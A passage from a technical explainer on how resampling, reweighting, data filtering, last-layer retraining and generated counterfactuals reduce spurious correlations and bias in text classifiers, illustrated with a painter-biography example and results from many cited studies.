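To remove both preferences, the developer has to balance all eight groups in the table. The smallest group has four painters, so subsampling every group to that size would leave 32 biographies. Oversampling to 336 per group would include each of those four painters' biographies 84 times. Reweighing is less extreme because it doesn't make members as common as non-members. Its largest weight is 7.5, for the six rejected oil painters who were members. Those six biographies would still count as much as 45 ordinary ones, and any quirks they share could become new cues for the classifier.

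Each additional yes-or-no feature doubles the number of groups. With two labels, k features make 2ᵏ⁺¹ groups, so ten features make 2,048. In a set of 1,000 biographies, at least half of those groups would be empty, and reweighting can't correct for an empty group because it has no examples to weight. The limit comes from the data rather than the software, since the reweighing function in AIF360, a toolkit for correcting bias in machine learning, accepts a list of features.

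Developers can reduce the number of groups by letting them overlap. Combining the eight identities marked in CivilComments with the two labels would make 512 separate groups. The standard evaluation uses 16 overlapping ones, such as toxic comments that mention Muslims and harmless comments that mention women. Developers can also merge the identities into a single feature, as in the table of comments above. This leaves four groups but balances the identities only on average. The merged feature could look perfectly balanced even if comments mentioning one religion tended to be labeled toxic and comments mentioning another tended to be labeled harmless. Neither option is practical for thousands of individual words, which require a different way of calculating weights.

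### Writing or collecting texts for small groups

New biographies of shortlisted watercolourists would be better than repeated ones because they add new information. To raise every group to 420 without repeats, the developer would need 680 more painters, half of them shortlisted watercolourists. If the archive has no more, the developer could generate text instead.

Reichert, Qiu and Bayrooti (2019), in *Reading Between the Demographic Lines*, applied the procedure to a large collection of online comments, 405,130 of which people had labeled for the identities they mentioned. Of the comments that mentioned an identity, 14.9% were toxic, compared with 6.8% of the others. The researchers wrote templates for three of the four groups, leaving out nontoxic comments that mentioned no identity because these covered too many topics. They filled the templates with identity terms and used a neural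 network to paraphrase the results. For example, one template produced "I am black and I feel that this issue is important to me", and the paraphrase replaced "issue" with "problem" and "important" with "significant".

They then combined real and generated comments and sampled 50,000 for each group. The marked comments included only 12,202 toxic ones without an identity, so most of that group's 50,000 were probably repeats or generated text. If one group's generated comments have a recognisable style, the classifier can learn to treat that style as a sign of the label. A developer who generates text should produce it the same way for both labels and check whether a classifier can distinguish it from real text.

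### Using a first model's mistakes

Marking the feature in every text is expensive, and a developer who hasn't identified the feature can't do it at all. Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues (2021), in *Just Train Twice*, use a first model to find texts that need more weight. A model that relies on a spurious correlation tends to misclassify the texts where the correlation fails, so they train one model briefly, collect its mistakes and train a second model with

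total loss = λ × (loss on the first model's mistakes) + (loss on all other texts)

The first model's training must stop early, because with longer training BERT fits nearly all of its training pairs, which would leave almost no mistakes to collect.

The medium-only painter model misclassifies the 180 rejected oil painters and the 80 shortlisted watercolourists, which are exactly the examples that need more weight. Multiplying their weight by λ divides the odds of being shortlisted by λ for oil and multiplies them by λ for watercolour, so the odds ratio is divided by λ². With λ = 3, the odds ratio falls from 9.33 to 1.04, and the new model's weight for oil falls to 0.04. With λ = 6, the odds ratio falls to 0.26 and the weight for oil to −1.35, so the new model favours watercolour. Liu and colleagues choose λ and the length of the first training run by checking worst-group accuracy on a smaller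 validation set, so they still need group markings for that set only.

In real datasets, the first model's mistakes are a less reliable guide to which texts need extra weight. In CivilComments, the group with the lowest accuracy made up 0.9% of the training data and 7.8% of the mistakes, and the model misclassified 96.9% of that group. In MultiNLI, the corresponding group made up 1.0% of the training data and only 2.2% of the mistakes, and the model classified a third of it correctly. Mistakes from other groups also receive the extra weight, and they can include texts that are hard for unrelated reasons and texts with wrong labels.

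### Removing the easiest texts

AFLite, another method that doesn't require a named feature, removes texts that are too easy to classify. *WinoGrande* (2019) introduced it for building a dataset of reasoning questions, and *Adversarial Filters of Dataset Biases* (Le Bras, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2020) studied it more generally.

AFLite first trains a network on a small part of the data and uses it to turn each remaining text into a list of numbers. It then trains many simple linear classifiers on random subsets of these lists and tests each one on the texts left out. A text's predictability score is the share of its tests in which a classifier got its label right. AFLite removes the texts with the highest scores and repeats the classifier training and scoring on the rest, until too few texts score above a chosen threshold or the dataset reaches its minimum size. Le Bras and colleagues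 used it to cut SNLI from about 550,000 sentence pairs to 182,000.

If the lists contained only the painters' medium, nearly all the shortlisted oil painters and rejected watercolourists would have high scores. AFLite would remove them until about 180 oil painters and 80 watercolourists remained with each label. That would leave 520 biographies, 200 more than subsampling to equal groups would leave, and oil would no longer predict the label.

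AFLite's weakness is that it also tends to remove texts that are easy to classify for good reasons. For example, a film review full of words like "terrible" is easy to classify because it expresses a clear opinion. The method is therefore most suitable for tasks in which a simple classifier should fail, such as comparing two sentences.

### Retraining only the last layer

All of these methods can require retraining an entire network. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) argue in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* that retraining the last layer is often enough. If that layer's inputs contain information about both the medium and the quality of the work, the developer only has to correct the weights on those inputs.

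An experiment with bird pictures provides evidence that networks keep the useful information. A network was trained on pictures in which water birds always appeared over water and land birds over land. Its worst-group accuracy was 38.4% on pictures with the opposite backgrounds, but 94% when the backgrounds were replaced with plain grey. The network had therefore learned to recognise the birds, although it usually relied on the background.

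Kirichenko and colleagues' method, Deep Feature Reweighting, first trains the whole network normally on all the training data. It then replaces the last layer with a logistic regression fitted to a small held-out set with groups of equal size. To build that set, they keep every example in the smallest group and draw the same number at random from each of the others. They repeat the sampling and fitting ten times and average the weights, so that they use more of the held-out data. Where groups overlap, as in CivilComments, they assign each text to the smallest group that contains it.

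This needs far fewer markings, but the balanced set can be very small. If the developer held out 200 of the 1,000 biographies in the original proportions, only 16 would belong to shortlisted watercolourists, so the balanced set would have 64. BERT represents each text with 768 numbers, which is enough for a logistic regression to fit 64 labels easily. Kirichenko and colleagues therefore add a penalty that sets many of the weights to zero.

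Later variants further reduce the need for markings. In *Towards Last-layer Retraining for Group Robustness with Fewer Annotations*, LaBonte, Muthukumar and Kumar (2023) compare the finished network with a version saved earlier in training. They adjust the last layer using only held-out texts on which the two disagree, because these include more texts from the worst group. People need to label less than 3% of the held-out texts, plus a small marked set for choosing settings.

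*Simple and Fast Group Robustness by Automatic Feature Reweighting* (2023) instead gives each held-out text a weight proportional to

e^(−γp) / (number of held-out texts with the same label)

where p is the first model's probability for the correct label. At γ = 0, this only balances the labels. Higher values of γ give more weight to texts that the first model got wrong. For the medium-only painter model, γ = 2.23 would reduce the weight for oil to zero, and a higher value would create a preference for watercolour.

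These variants worked mainly because they balanced the groups indirectly. *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* (Hill, LaBonte and colleagues, 2025) found that retraining the last layer gave no improvement over ordinary training when the held-out set had the same group balance as the training set.

Whitening changes the network's output instead of the training texts. Holstege, Wouters and colleagues (2026) explain in *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes* that the penalty on large weights favours features that vary a lot. Suppose the number representing oil has five times the spread of the number representing quality. Oil then needs only a fifth of the weight to have the same effect on the score, so the usual squared penalty on it is 25 times smaller. Whitening removes this advantage by rescaling the network's output so that every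 direction has the same spread and none are correlated. It requires no group markings, and developers can combine it with Deep Feature Reweighting. But it relies on the unwanted feature varying a lot. If oil left only a faint trace in the network's output, whitening would amplify it.

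## How well does resampling work, and what does it cost?

In the one-feature painter model, resampling reduces the weight for oil to exactly zero. A network can learn from many other features, so the developer has to retrain and retest it to find out how much resampling helped. In tests on text, balancing the groups has improved worst-group accuracy by more than ten percentage points in some cases and hardly at all in others.

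### Adding harmless comments

Dixon and colleagues repaired their toxicity classifier by adding texts. They had trained it on 127,820 comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages. To find the skew, they listed 51 identity terms and compared how often each occurred in toxic comments and in all comments. Some were much more common in toxic comments, but others were not:

| Term | Share of toxic comments | Share of all comments |
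|---|---|---|
| gay | 3% | 0.5% |
| homosexual | 0.8% | 0.2% |
| queer | 0.30% | 0.06% |
| muslim | 0.2% | 0.1% |
| atheist | 0.09% | 0.10% |
| bisexual | 0.01% | 0.03% |

In the test set, 9.6% of comments were toxic. If the training data had the same share, about 640 training comments contained "gay", and about 370 of those (58%) were toxic.

For each of the most skewed terms, Dixon and colleagues added harmless texts until the toxic share of texts containing the term matched that of the whole dataset. Reweighing aims for the same proportions by changing weights. "Gay" alone would need roughly 3,200 extra texts, and they added 4,620 in total. All came from Wikipedia articles, which they assumed to be harmless. When they labelled 1,000 texts to check, 99.5% were harmless. They also balanced short and long texts separately, because toxic comments tend to be short and their network was sensitive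 to length. If all the added texts had been long, the network might have learned that "gay" is harmless only in long comments.

As a control, they trained another version with 4,620 random passages from Wikipedia articles. They tested all three versions on artificial sentences containing identity terms. They measured how far each term's false-positive rate (the share of harmless sentences labelled toxic) was from the overall rate, and added up these gaps across all the terms. They did the same for the false-negative rate (the share of toxic sentences labelled harmless).

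| Version | Sum of false-positive gaps | Sum of false-negative gaps | Score on ordinary comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 74.13 | 36.73 | 0.960 |
| Random passages added | 77.72 | 36.91 | 0.957 |
| Harmless texts with identity terms added | 52.94 | 30.73 | 0.959 |

The researchers trained each version ten times. If the sums cover all ten runs, as their size suggests, the average false-positive gap fell from about 15 percentage points to about 10. The control shows that extra text alone did not cause the improvement. But about 70% of the false-positive gap remained, and the test covered only identity terms the researchers had thought of.

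### Simple balancing and more complex methods

Idrissi and colleagues compared methods on four standard benchmarks, two of images and two of text. For each method, they tried 50 random combinations of settings such as learning rate, and trained five times with each. The table shows BERT's worst-group accuracy on the text benchmarks.

| Method | Needs group labels for training | Sentence pairs (MultiNLI) | Online comments (CivilComments) |
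|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | No | 67.6% | 61.3% |
| Just Train Twice | No | 67.5% | 67.8% |
| Reweighting to balance labels | No | 68.0% | 67.5% |
| Subsampling to balance labels | No | 64.9% | 51.2% |
| Reweighting to balance groups | Yes | 69.6% | 72.0% |
| Subsampling to balance groups | Yes | 68.9% | 71.8% |
| Group distributionally robust optimisation | Yes | 78.0% | 69.9% |

Balancing the groups improved worst-group accuracy by more than ten points on online comments, where it did at least as well as the more complex methods. It added only one or two points on MultiNLI's sentence pairs, and even that gain may be noise. MultiNLI's labels are already nearly equal, so balancing them changes very little, yet the two ways of doing so gave results three points apart.

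Idrissi and colleagues suggest that balancing is too drastic for the sentence pairs. Only 7% of the pairs have a negation word in the second sentence, so a network already has to learn other features to do well. Subsampling the groups removes the link between negation and contradiction, but also discards about 96% of the pairs. Group distributionally robust optimisation keeps all the pairs and corrects the skew more flexibly. Still, BERT did about as well on its worst group with 4% of the data as with all of it.

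Subsampling was also the fastest method. Across the four benchmarks, one pass through the data typically took five minutes with subsampled groups and 39 minutes with ordinary training.

### Group labels for choosing the model

All of these results depend on a validation set with group labels. Idrissi and colleagues used it to choose the settings and the stopping point that gave the highest worst-group accuracy. They then chose again using average accuracy, which requires no group labels. The table shows worst-group accuracy averaged over all four benchmarks.

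| Method | Model chosen by worst-group accuracy | Model chosen by average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 73.5% | 57.9% |
| Just Train Twice | 74.1% | 54.4% |
| Reweighting to balance groups | 78.4% | 61.2% |
| Subsampling to balance groups | 78.8% | 68.4% |
| Group distributionally robust optimisation | 80.5% | 65.6% |

Training normally and choosing the model by worst-group accuracy worked better than using any balancing method and choosing the model by average accuracy. A developer who can mark only a few hundred texts should therefore start with the validation set. The smallest group may still be too small for a precise estimate of its accuracy. With only 16 shortlisted watercolourists among 200 held-out biographies, one error would change that group's accuracy by six points.

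### When dropping texts works better than reweighting them

Subsampling and reweighting groups gave similar results when Idrissi and colleagues could choose the settings freely. When they considered only models trained to the end with a weak penalty on large weights, average worst-group accuracy fell by 12.0 points with reweighting and by only 1.5 points with subsampling.

One reason is that a large network can memorise exceptions. Suppose it learns to use the medium for the 740 painters whose results match it, and memorises the names of the other 260. It then classifies every training biography correctly, so the loss on the 80 shortlisted watercolourists is already close to zero and giving them extra weight has little effect. The network hasn't memorised a new watercolourist's name, so it falls back on the medium. If the developer instead keeps 80 painters from each group, the medium predicts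 the correct result for only half of them, and the network gains nothing by learning it first.

Idrissi and colleagues demonstrated this with artificial data adapted from *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations* (2020), by Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues. Each example had a core feature that determined the label, a spurious feature that was easier to learn, and 1,200 noise features. With ordinary training, the model used the spurious feature for the common groups and used the noise to memorise the examples in the rare groups. Subsampling made it use the core feature. Reweighting also worked, but only if training stopped at the right time.

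The other reason is that extreme examples pull the boundary between labels towards them. *Why does Throwing Away Data Improve Worst-Group Error?* shows that the strength of this pull depends on how widely the examples are spread. Suppose a classifier rates painters' work on a single scale. Ratings average −4 for rejected painters and +4 for shortlisted ones, and each group's ratings follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. The best boundary is 0. The training data contain 10,000 rejected painters and 100 shortlisted ones.

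The highest of 10,000 such ratings is typically about 3.9 above the average, which puts the best-rated rejected painter at −0.1. The lowest of 100 is typically about 2.5 below the average, so the worst-rated shortlisted painter is at 1.5. A classifier that puts the boundary halfway between them, at 0.7, will wrongly reject new painters who deserve a place but have ratings between 0 and 0.7. If the developer keeps only 100 rejected painters, the best-rated of them is typically at about −1.5, and the boundary moves back to about 0.

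The advantage disappears if the ratings are spread evenly between fixed limits. The highest of 100 ratings is then almost as high as the highest of 10,000, so the boundary barely moves. When the labels are balanced but the groups differ in size, extreme examples from the larger groups can tilt the boundary towards the spurious feature.

The theorems apply to linear classifiers that fit all their training data. The experiments supporting them used only images. In one experiment, a network identified blond hair in photographs of celebrities. Retraining its last layer on balanced groups raised accuracy on the worst-performing group from 36% to 83%, while average accuracy fell from 95% to 91%.

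### How balancing labels can backfire

A developer without group labels can still balance the classes, but the result depends heavily on the method. In *The Group Robustness is in the Details* (2024), LaBonte, Hill and colleagues trained BERT on the CivilComments data for 20 passes, until it fitted the training comments almost perfectly. Harmless comments outnumber toxic ones by almost eight to one, so balancing the classes means using each toxic comment about eight times as often as each harmless one. Worst-group accuracy fell sharply during training and ended no better than without balancing. Giving toxic comments more weight in the loss had the same effect.

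The researchers believe that the network overfitted to the smallest group, toxic comments that mention no identity. Idrissi and colleagues avoided the collapse by stopping after about four passes, but they used group labels to decide when to stop.

Dropping harmless comments avoids the repetition, but it can hurt a small group that has the more common label. LaBonte and colleagues give an example from a set of bird pictures in which land birds outnumber water birds by 3.3 to one and only 184 land birds appear over water. Dropping land birds until the labels are balanced leaves about 56 of those 184, and worst-group accuracy falls.

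LaBonte and colleagues therefore combined the two methods. They first dropped some examples with the common label, then drew examples with the rarer label more often to balance the rest. For CivilComments, the best ratio after the first step was three harmless comments to one toxic comment. This keeps all 30,515 toxic comments and about 91,500 of the 238,523 harmless ones. Each toxic comment is then used three times as often as a harmless one, instead of eight times. BERT's worst-group accuracy reached 77.6%, higher than with any of the three simpler ways of balancing labels. The combined method also worked best for the birds, but dropping examples alone worked better for the celebrity photographs.

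Choosing the ratio did not require group labels. Picking the model with the best accuracy on its worst label led to the same choice as picking by worst-group accuracy on all three datasets where the labels were unequal.

LaBonte and colleagues tested BERT models with 4.4 million to 109 million parameters, all small by current standards. Larger models generally did better with suitable balancing, but without it they did no better or even did worse. LaBonte and colleagues also report that the 2020 paper by Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues found that widening an image network lowered its worst-group accuracy under ordinary training.

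### Accuracy on biographies and tweets

Shen, Han and colleagues (2022), in *Optimising Equal Opportunity Fairness in Model Training*, measured the costs on the occupation biographies that De-Arteaga and colleagues had collected. They used 257,000 biographies to train a small network on BERT's output, without changing BERT itself. They combined the differences between women and men in all 28 occupations into one figure:

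gender gap = √(average over occupations of (share of women correct − share of men correct)²)

| Training | Accuracy | Average F1 across occupations | Gender gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 82.2% | 76.0% | 16.7 points |
| Subsampled | 78.5% | 67.7% | 9.2 points |
| Reweighted | 76.2% | 69.2% | 8.6 points |
| FairBatch | 81.8% | 75.1% | 10.8 points |

Subsampling, which dropped biographies until each occupation had equal numbers of women and men, nearly halved the gender gap but lowered accuracy by 3.7 points. Average F1, which counts every occupation equally, fell by more than eight points, so the loss was probably concentrated in the rarer occupations, which had few biographies to begin with.

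Reweighting gave equal influence to every combination of occupation and gender, so it also balanced the occupations, although the original collection had 84 times as many biographies of professors as of rappers. This probably explains why reweighting lost the most accuracy.

FairBatch, a method from 2021, measures the gap between groups during training and adjusts how often it samples from each group accordingly. It achieved most of the reduction in the gender gap and lost only 0.4 points of accuracy.

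In a second experiment, Shen and colleagues found that balancing improved accuracy. The classifier labeled tweets as happy or sad. In the 100,000 training tweets, 80% of those in African American English were happy, compared with 20% of those in Standard American English. Subsampling to equal groups left 40,000 tweets, but it raised accuracy from 72.1% to 76.2% and reduced the gap between the two varieties of English from 40.2 points to 15.0. Reweighting gave almost the same results.

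The two experiments had different results partly because their test sets differed. The test tweets were balanced, so using the variety of English as a cue for mood lowered accuracy. The test biographies had roughly the same gender skew as the training biographies, so gender remained a useful cue, and a classifier that used it less lost some accuracy. Shen and colleagues also attribute the lower accuracy on biographies to the loss of training data. A developer can separate these two causes by also testing on balanced data.

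### Removing only the harmful texts

Subsampling chooses at random which texts to drop from a group, although some do more harm than others. Jain, Hamidieh and colleagues, in *Improving Subgroup Robustness via Data Selection* (2024), proposed a method called D3M that looks for the most harmful ones. Like influence functions, it estimates how each training text affects the model's confidence in the correct label for other texts. It averages these effects over each group in a validation set, then combines the groups:

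score of text i = Σ e^(loss of group g) × (effect of text i on group g) / Σ e^(loss of group g)

D3M gives more weight to groups with a high loss, and it removes texts with negative scores. In the medium-only painter model, the weight e^loss is 1/0.7 = 1.4 for shortlisted oil painters and 1/0.3 = 3.3 for rejected ones. Adding another shortlisted oil painter raises the model's confidence in the correct label for the first group and lowers it for the second by the same amount. The score is negative because the second group has the larger weight. In such a simple model, every shortlisted oil painter would get the same negative score, and removing them all would be a large overcorrection. In a network, scores vary within a group, so D3M can keep the less harmful texts.

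On the MultiNLI sentence pairs, worst-group accuracy was 76.0% with D3M, compared with 67.2% for ordinary training, 67.8% for subsampled groups and 68.4% for reweighted groups. Group distributionally robust optimisation did slightly better, at 77.7%, but it needs group labels for all the training data, whereas D3M needs them only for the validation set.

Jain and colleagues tested D3M on a task that classified people in photographs as young or old. Balancing the groups by subsampling meant removing 30,000 of the 50,000 photographs. D3M removed only about 10,000 and achieved a worst-group accuracy of 75.6%, compared with 68.5% for subsampling. Many of the photographs with the lowest scores had wrong labels, such as people with platinum blond hair labelled as having grey hair, so part of the gain may have come from removing errors. D3M saves data and labelling but requires much more computation,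 because its estimates normally average the results from 100 trained models.

### Balanced subsets that did worse than random ones

Other selection methods aim to make training cheaper. A coreset is a small part of a dataset chosen to train a model nearly as well as the whole. Dharmasiri, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Coreset Selection on Spurious Correlations and Group Robustness*, tested whether such subsets strengthen or weaken spurious correlations. They measured the skew in each subset by

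bias level = the largest value of P(feature | label) / P(feature)

Watercolour painters make up 64% of rejected painters but 40% of all painters, so the bias level is 0.64/0.40 = 1.6. A balanced set has a bias level of 1.

The experiments covered eight image datasets and two text datasets. The table shows BERT's worst-group accuracy on the text datasets after training on 40% of the data. A text is "hard" if a model trained on the full dataset gave its correct label a low probability, and "typical" if it is among the closest to the centre of a cluster of similar texts.

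| How they chose the subset | Online comments (CivilComments) | Sentence pairs (MultiNLI) |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 77.4% | 60.5% |
| At random, with groups balanced | 72.0% | 57.6% |
| Hardest texts | 63.0% | 46.0% |
| Easiest texts | 43.2% | 46.0% |
| Most typical texts | 79.3% | 58.3% |

Balancing the groups worked better than taking a random subset on seven of the eight image datasets but on neither text dataset, possibly because the text subsets could not be fully balanced. A balanced subset containing 40% of CivilComments would need about 26,900 comments from each of the four groups, but two of the groups have fewer than 18,000 each. The same fraction of MultiNLI would need about 13,700 pairs per group, but the smallest group has 1,521.

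Dharmasiri and colleagues also equalised the labels in the random subsets as far as the data allowed, which for the online comments would leave about 2.5 harmless comments for every toxic one. This ratio is close to the three-to-one mixture that worked best for LaBonte and colleagues, and worst-group accuracy was almost the same.

Choosing the hardest examples usually lowered the bias level but did not reliably improve worst-group accuracy. In very small image subsets with equal numbers from each group, choosing the hardest examples within every group did worse than choosing at random. Many hard examples have wrong labels or unusual content. The bias level alone therefore does not show whether a subset will train a good classifier.

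### Generated opposites and fresh ordinary texts

A more recent approach uses a language model to write the examples that a dataset lacks. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling* (Román Jaimes, 2025) applied it to SNLI sentence pairs, first finding two-word phrases that strongly predicted a label. For example, "nobody is" occurred 1,784 times in the second sentence, and the pair was labeled a contradiction every time.

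OpenAI's GPT-5-mini then rewrote the first sentence of pairs containing such phrases so that the correct label changed. It left the second sentence unchanged, so each phrase now appeared with two labels. Román Jaimes kept a rewritten pair only if both GPT-5-mini and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash approved it.

Training on these pairs alone made the classifier, a small network called ELECTRA, worse at ordinary pairs. Román Jaimes therefore mixed 14,631 original pairs and a rewritten version of each with 29,262 ordinary pairs, drawing a new random sample of ordinary pairs for each pass through the data. This let the classifier see more of the original dataset without letting it outweigh the corrections. The last column of the table shows how often the classifier got both an original pair and its rewritten version right.

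| Training | Accuracy on ordinary pairs | Both versions correct |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 89.4% | 63.5% |
| Further training without the ordinary pairs | 84.1% | 81.0% |
| Further training with new ordinary pairs in each pass | 88.4% | 81.0% |

Mixing in ordinary pairs recovered most of the lost accuracy without reducing the gain on rewritten pairs. But the test was small, with only 468 originals and their rewritten versions, and GPT-5-mini wrote the new sentences in both the training data and the test. The classifier may therefore have learned that model's editing style as well as becoming less dependent on the phrases. A test with sentences written by people would help separate the two effects.

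### Groups that nobody marked

Most of these methods need group labels for at least a validation set, so they help only with features that somebody has already identified. Jain and colleagues also tested a version of D3M that identifies groups using validation examples whose predictions depend on unusual training examples. Its worst-group accuracy on MultiNLI was 75.0%, one point lower than with group labels. For this dataset, however, the researchers looked through the candidate groupings and chose one that separated pairs with and without negation, so they still had to know what to look for.

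Li, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Let Samples Speak*, look for texts whose internal representation is closer to the average for another label than to the average for their own. In a simplified mathematical model, they prove that this separates the exceptions from the other texts if the spurious feature is strong enough. Suppose the feature agrees with the label in a share ρ of the texts and has B times as much influence on the representation as the useful feature. The condition is equivalent to

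(2ρ − 1) × B² > 1

The medium matches the jury's decision for 74% of the painters, so a preference would go undetected unless B were more than 1.44. After finding the groups, the method removes the spurious feature from the representation and retrains the classifier on balanced samples. Li and colleagues report that this improved worst-group accuracy by an average of 20% over ordinary training on image and text tasks. Retraining with UNMASK's automatically proposed groups also improved BERT's performance on online comments in 2026, but made it worse on sentence pairs.

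Shen and colleagues warn that correcting for one attribute does not guarantee fairness for others. Subsampling can make matters worse for a group left out of the balancing, because it removes examples without regard to membership in that group. Suppose the developer balances the painters by medium, keeping 80 biographies from each of the four groups. The original data include 100 members of the artists' association, ten of whom the jury rejected. On average, about 26 members would remain, including fewer than four rejected ones. The counts would no longer lead the classifier to favour oil, but it would have very few examples from which to learn that the jury sometimes rejects members.

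## Why can a preference survive balanced data, and what helps then?

When the developer balances the painters by medium, the medium alone no longer predicts the jury's decision. But the network's input is the whole biography, and it may still learn the preference from combinations of words, from its pretraining text, or because one group has too few examples. Serrano, Dodge and Smith (2023), in *Stubborn Lexical Bias in Data and Models*, tested whether preferences remain after balancing thousands of words at once.

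### Balancing thousands of words

They first needed a way to detect preferences with an ordinary test set, which has the same skews as the training data. For each word, they split the test texts containing it into those with the word's usual label and those with any other label. In SNLI, for example, the usual label for "nobody" is contradiction, since 2,368 training pairs containing the word are contradictions and only 13 are not. A classifier without a preference should be about equally accurate on both sets, while one that relies on "nobody" should do better on the contradictions.

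A permutation test calculates how likely such a difference would be by chance. Suppose a test set has 20 oil painters, of whom the jury shortlisted 14. The classifier is right about 13 of those 14 but only two of the six rejected painters. If its 15 correct answers were spread at random over the 20 painters, the probability that at least 13 would fall among the shortlisted ones is

[C(14,13) × C(6,2) + C(14,14) × C(6,1)] / C(20,15) = 216/15,504 = 0.014

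where C(n,k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. This probability, the p-value, measures the strength of the evidence for a preference and not the preference's size. With ten times as many painters and the same accuracies, it would be less than one in a trillion, although the preference would be no stronger.

Serrano and colleagues pooled the 50 words most associated with each label so that one test covered them all. They ran this test on RoBERTa models trained on SNLI, QNLI and QQP. In QNLI, the classifier decides whether a sentence answers a question, and in QQP, it decides whether two questions mean the same thing. No single word should determine the label in any of these tasks.

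They then reweighted the training data and trained new models. Giving one weight to each group, as Kamiran and Calders did, is impossible here because thousands of words would create far more groups than there are texts. Instead, they looked for a weight for each text that would bring every word and label as close as possible to

(weight of texts with the word and the label) / (weight of all texts with the word) = 1 / (number of labels)

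The reweighting was designed to balance nearly every word that occurred at least 100 times. The table shows the average skew, meaning how far a label's share among texts with a given word is from its expected share. The last two columns give the same measure for 200 randomly chosen pairs of neighbouring words, which the reweighting was not designed to balance.

| Dataset | Words balanced | Word skew before | Word skew after | Word-pair skew before | Word-pair skew after |
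|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 3,866 | 0.057 | 0.040 | 0.059 | 0.122 |
| QNLI | 3,770 | 0.042 | 0.012 | 0.134 | 0.173 |
| QQP | 4,386 | 0.154 | 0.047 | 0.215 | 0.224 |
| MNLI | 6,854 | 0.022 | 0.084 | – | – |

Reweighting made the skew worse in MNLI, which had little to begin with, so the researchers trained no models on it. On the other three datasets, they trained RoBERTa three times with each set of weights. They also trained LSTMs from scratch, once each, to test whether any remaining preference came from RoBERTa's pretraining.

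| Model and dataset | p-value, ordinary data | p-value, reweighted data |
|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa, SNLI | 10⁻³⁵ to 10⁻²³ | about 10⁻¹⁴ |
| RoBERTa, QQP | 10⁻²⁶ to 10⁻¹⁷ | 10⁻¹⁹ to 10⁻⁵ |
| RoBERTa, QNLI | 0.006 to 0.05 | 0.26 to 0.76 |
| LSTM, SNLI | 10⁻⁸² | 10⁻⁷⁵ |
| LSTM, QQP | 10⁻⁶³⁸ | 10⁻⁷⁶² |
| LSTM, QNLI | 10⁻⁶¹ | 10⁻¹⁰ |

After reweighting, RoBERTa still showed very strong evidence of preferences on SNLI and QQP, but not on QNLI, where the evidence had been fairly weak even before reweighting. The LSTMs showed strong evidence on all three datasets, so pretraining cannot fully explain the preferences. Serrano and colleagues concluded that changing the training data may not be enough to remove them.

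The SNLI results alone don't support a conclusion that strong, because the average word skew fell by only 30%, leaving the data far from balanced. QQP is better evidence because its skew fell by 70%. Texts with unusual labels may also be harder to classify for other reasons, which would produce a low p-value without any preference. P-values also don't measure the size of a preference, so a developer can't tell from them whether reweighting halved the preferences or barely changed them.

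### Combinations of words

Reweighting can increase the skew in word pairs because each weight applies to everything in a text. Reweighting the painters by medium gave each shortlisted oil painter a weight of 0.71 and each rejected one 1.67. Suppose "oil on copper" occurs in ten shortlisted and ten rejected biographies, so it doesn't predict the label in the original data. After reweighting, the two sets count as 7.1 and 16.7 painters. Only 30% of the weight is then on shortlisted painters, and the classifier could learn a preference against copper.

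Serrano and colleagues suggest that models may learn preferences for single words through skewed pairs like this one. They did not balance the pairs and retrain, so the explanation is untested.

Balancing ever longer combinations of words eventually removes the information a classifier needs for its task. Schwartz and Stanovsky show this with a label that depends on whether exactly one of two words is present. Each word occurs equally often with both labels, so all the useful information is in the pair. If a developer balances the pairs as well, a classifier has nothing left to learn. Balancing every combination up to the length of the longest text would make each text equally common with every label. Filtering methods such as AFLite move the data toward this result, since a stronger filtering model finds and removes subtler patterns.

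This is an argument against trying to remove every correlation, which few developers need to do. A developer correcting a preference for oil only needs to balance the medium and its proxies. Schwartz and Stanovsky accept that balancing removes some spurious correlations and helps models generalise. They also make an exception for social stereotypes, which they think models should be discouraged from using even as a default.

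They recommend letting classifiers abstain when a text is unclear. In one example, a reviewer writes that, "to my great surprise", a film was not what they had expected. A RoBERTa model labelled this favourable with 99.99% confidence, although the reviewer could equally have been disappointed. Allowing a classifier to abstain would reduce the need to rely on words like "great". But the high confidence is also a problem for the proposal, because a model can abstain on unclear texts only if it can detect its own uncertainty.

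### Too few examples, pretraining and long training

Reweighting can't add variety to the training data. In SNLI, only 13 pairs with "nobody" are not contradictions. To give each label a third of the word's weight without reducing the weight of the contradictions, those 13 would have to count as 4,736 pairs, or about 364 each. The model would still have only 13 examples to learn from. Some of the rare examples may also be poor ones. "Favorite" usually goes with the "might be true" label because SNLI's first sentences describe photographs, which rarely show what anyone likes best. A pair with "favorite" and a different label is therefore more likely to be odd or mislabelled, and reweighting makes it count more.

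Pretraining can give a model word associations that remain even when the developer tries to remove them from the fine-tuning data. Steed and colleagues found that skews in the fine-tuning data explained most of the variation in the finished classifiers' biases, while differences in the language model before fine-tuning had little effect (described in Panda, Kobren and colleagues, 2022, *Don't Just Clean It, Proxy Clean It*). Yet they also found that deleting identity terms from the fine-tuning data reduced bias only in models without pretraining. Panda and colleagues suspect that this is because models like BERT learn by predicting hidden words from the words around them. A model pretrained on many uses of "her husband" can associate "husband" with women even if the fine-tuning data contain no pronouns.

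Developers can also try to correct the language model before fine-tuning it for their own task. *On Transferability of Bias Mitigation Effects in Language Model Fine-Tuning* (2020) describes fine-tuning a model on one task with a bias-reducing objective, replacing its last layer, and then fine-tuning it normally on another task. The paper reports that the initial correction can reduce bias in the second task. This is hard to reconcile with the finding that differences before fine-tuning matter little, though the two results may depend on how each team reduced bias.

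Weights can lose their effect if training is long. Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, gave one label up to 256 times the weight of the other. The weights strongly affected predictions early in training, but networks trained with different weights eventually made similar predictions. For BERT trained to recognise paraphrases, this took more than 100 passes through the data with the most extreme weights, while developers usually stop after three or four. *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning* (2021) analyses theoretically how weights affect how quickly linear models converge. *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift* (2025) reports results consistent with Byrd and Lipton's on small datasets.

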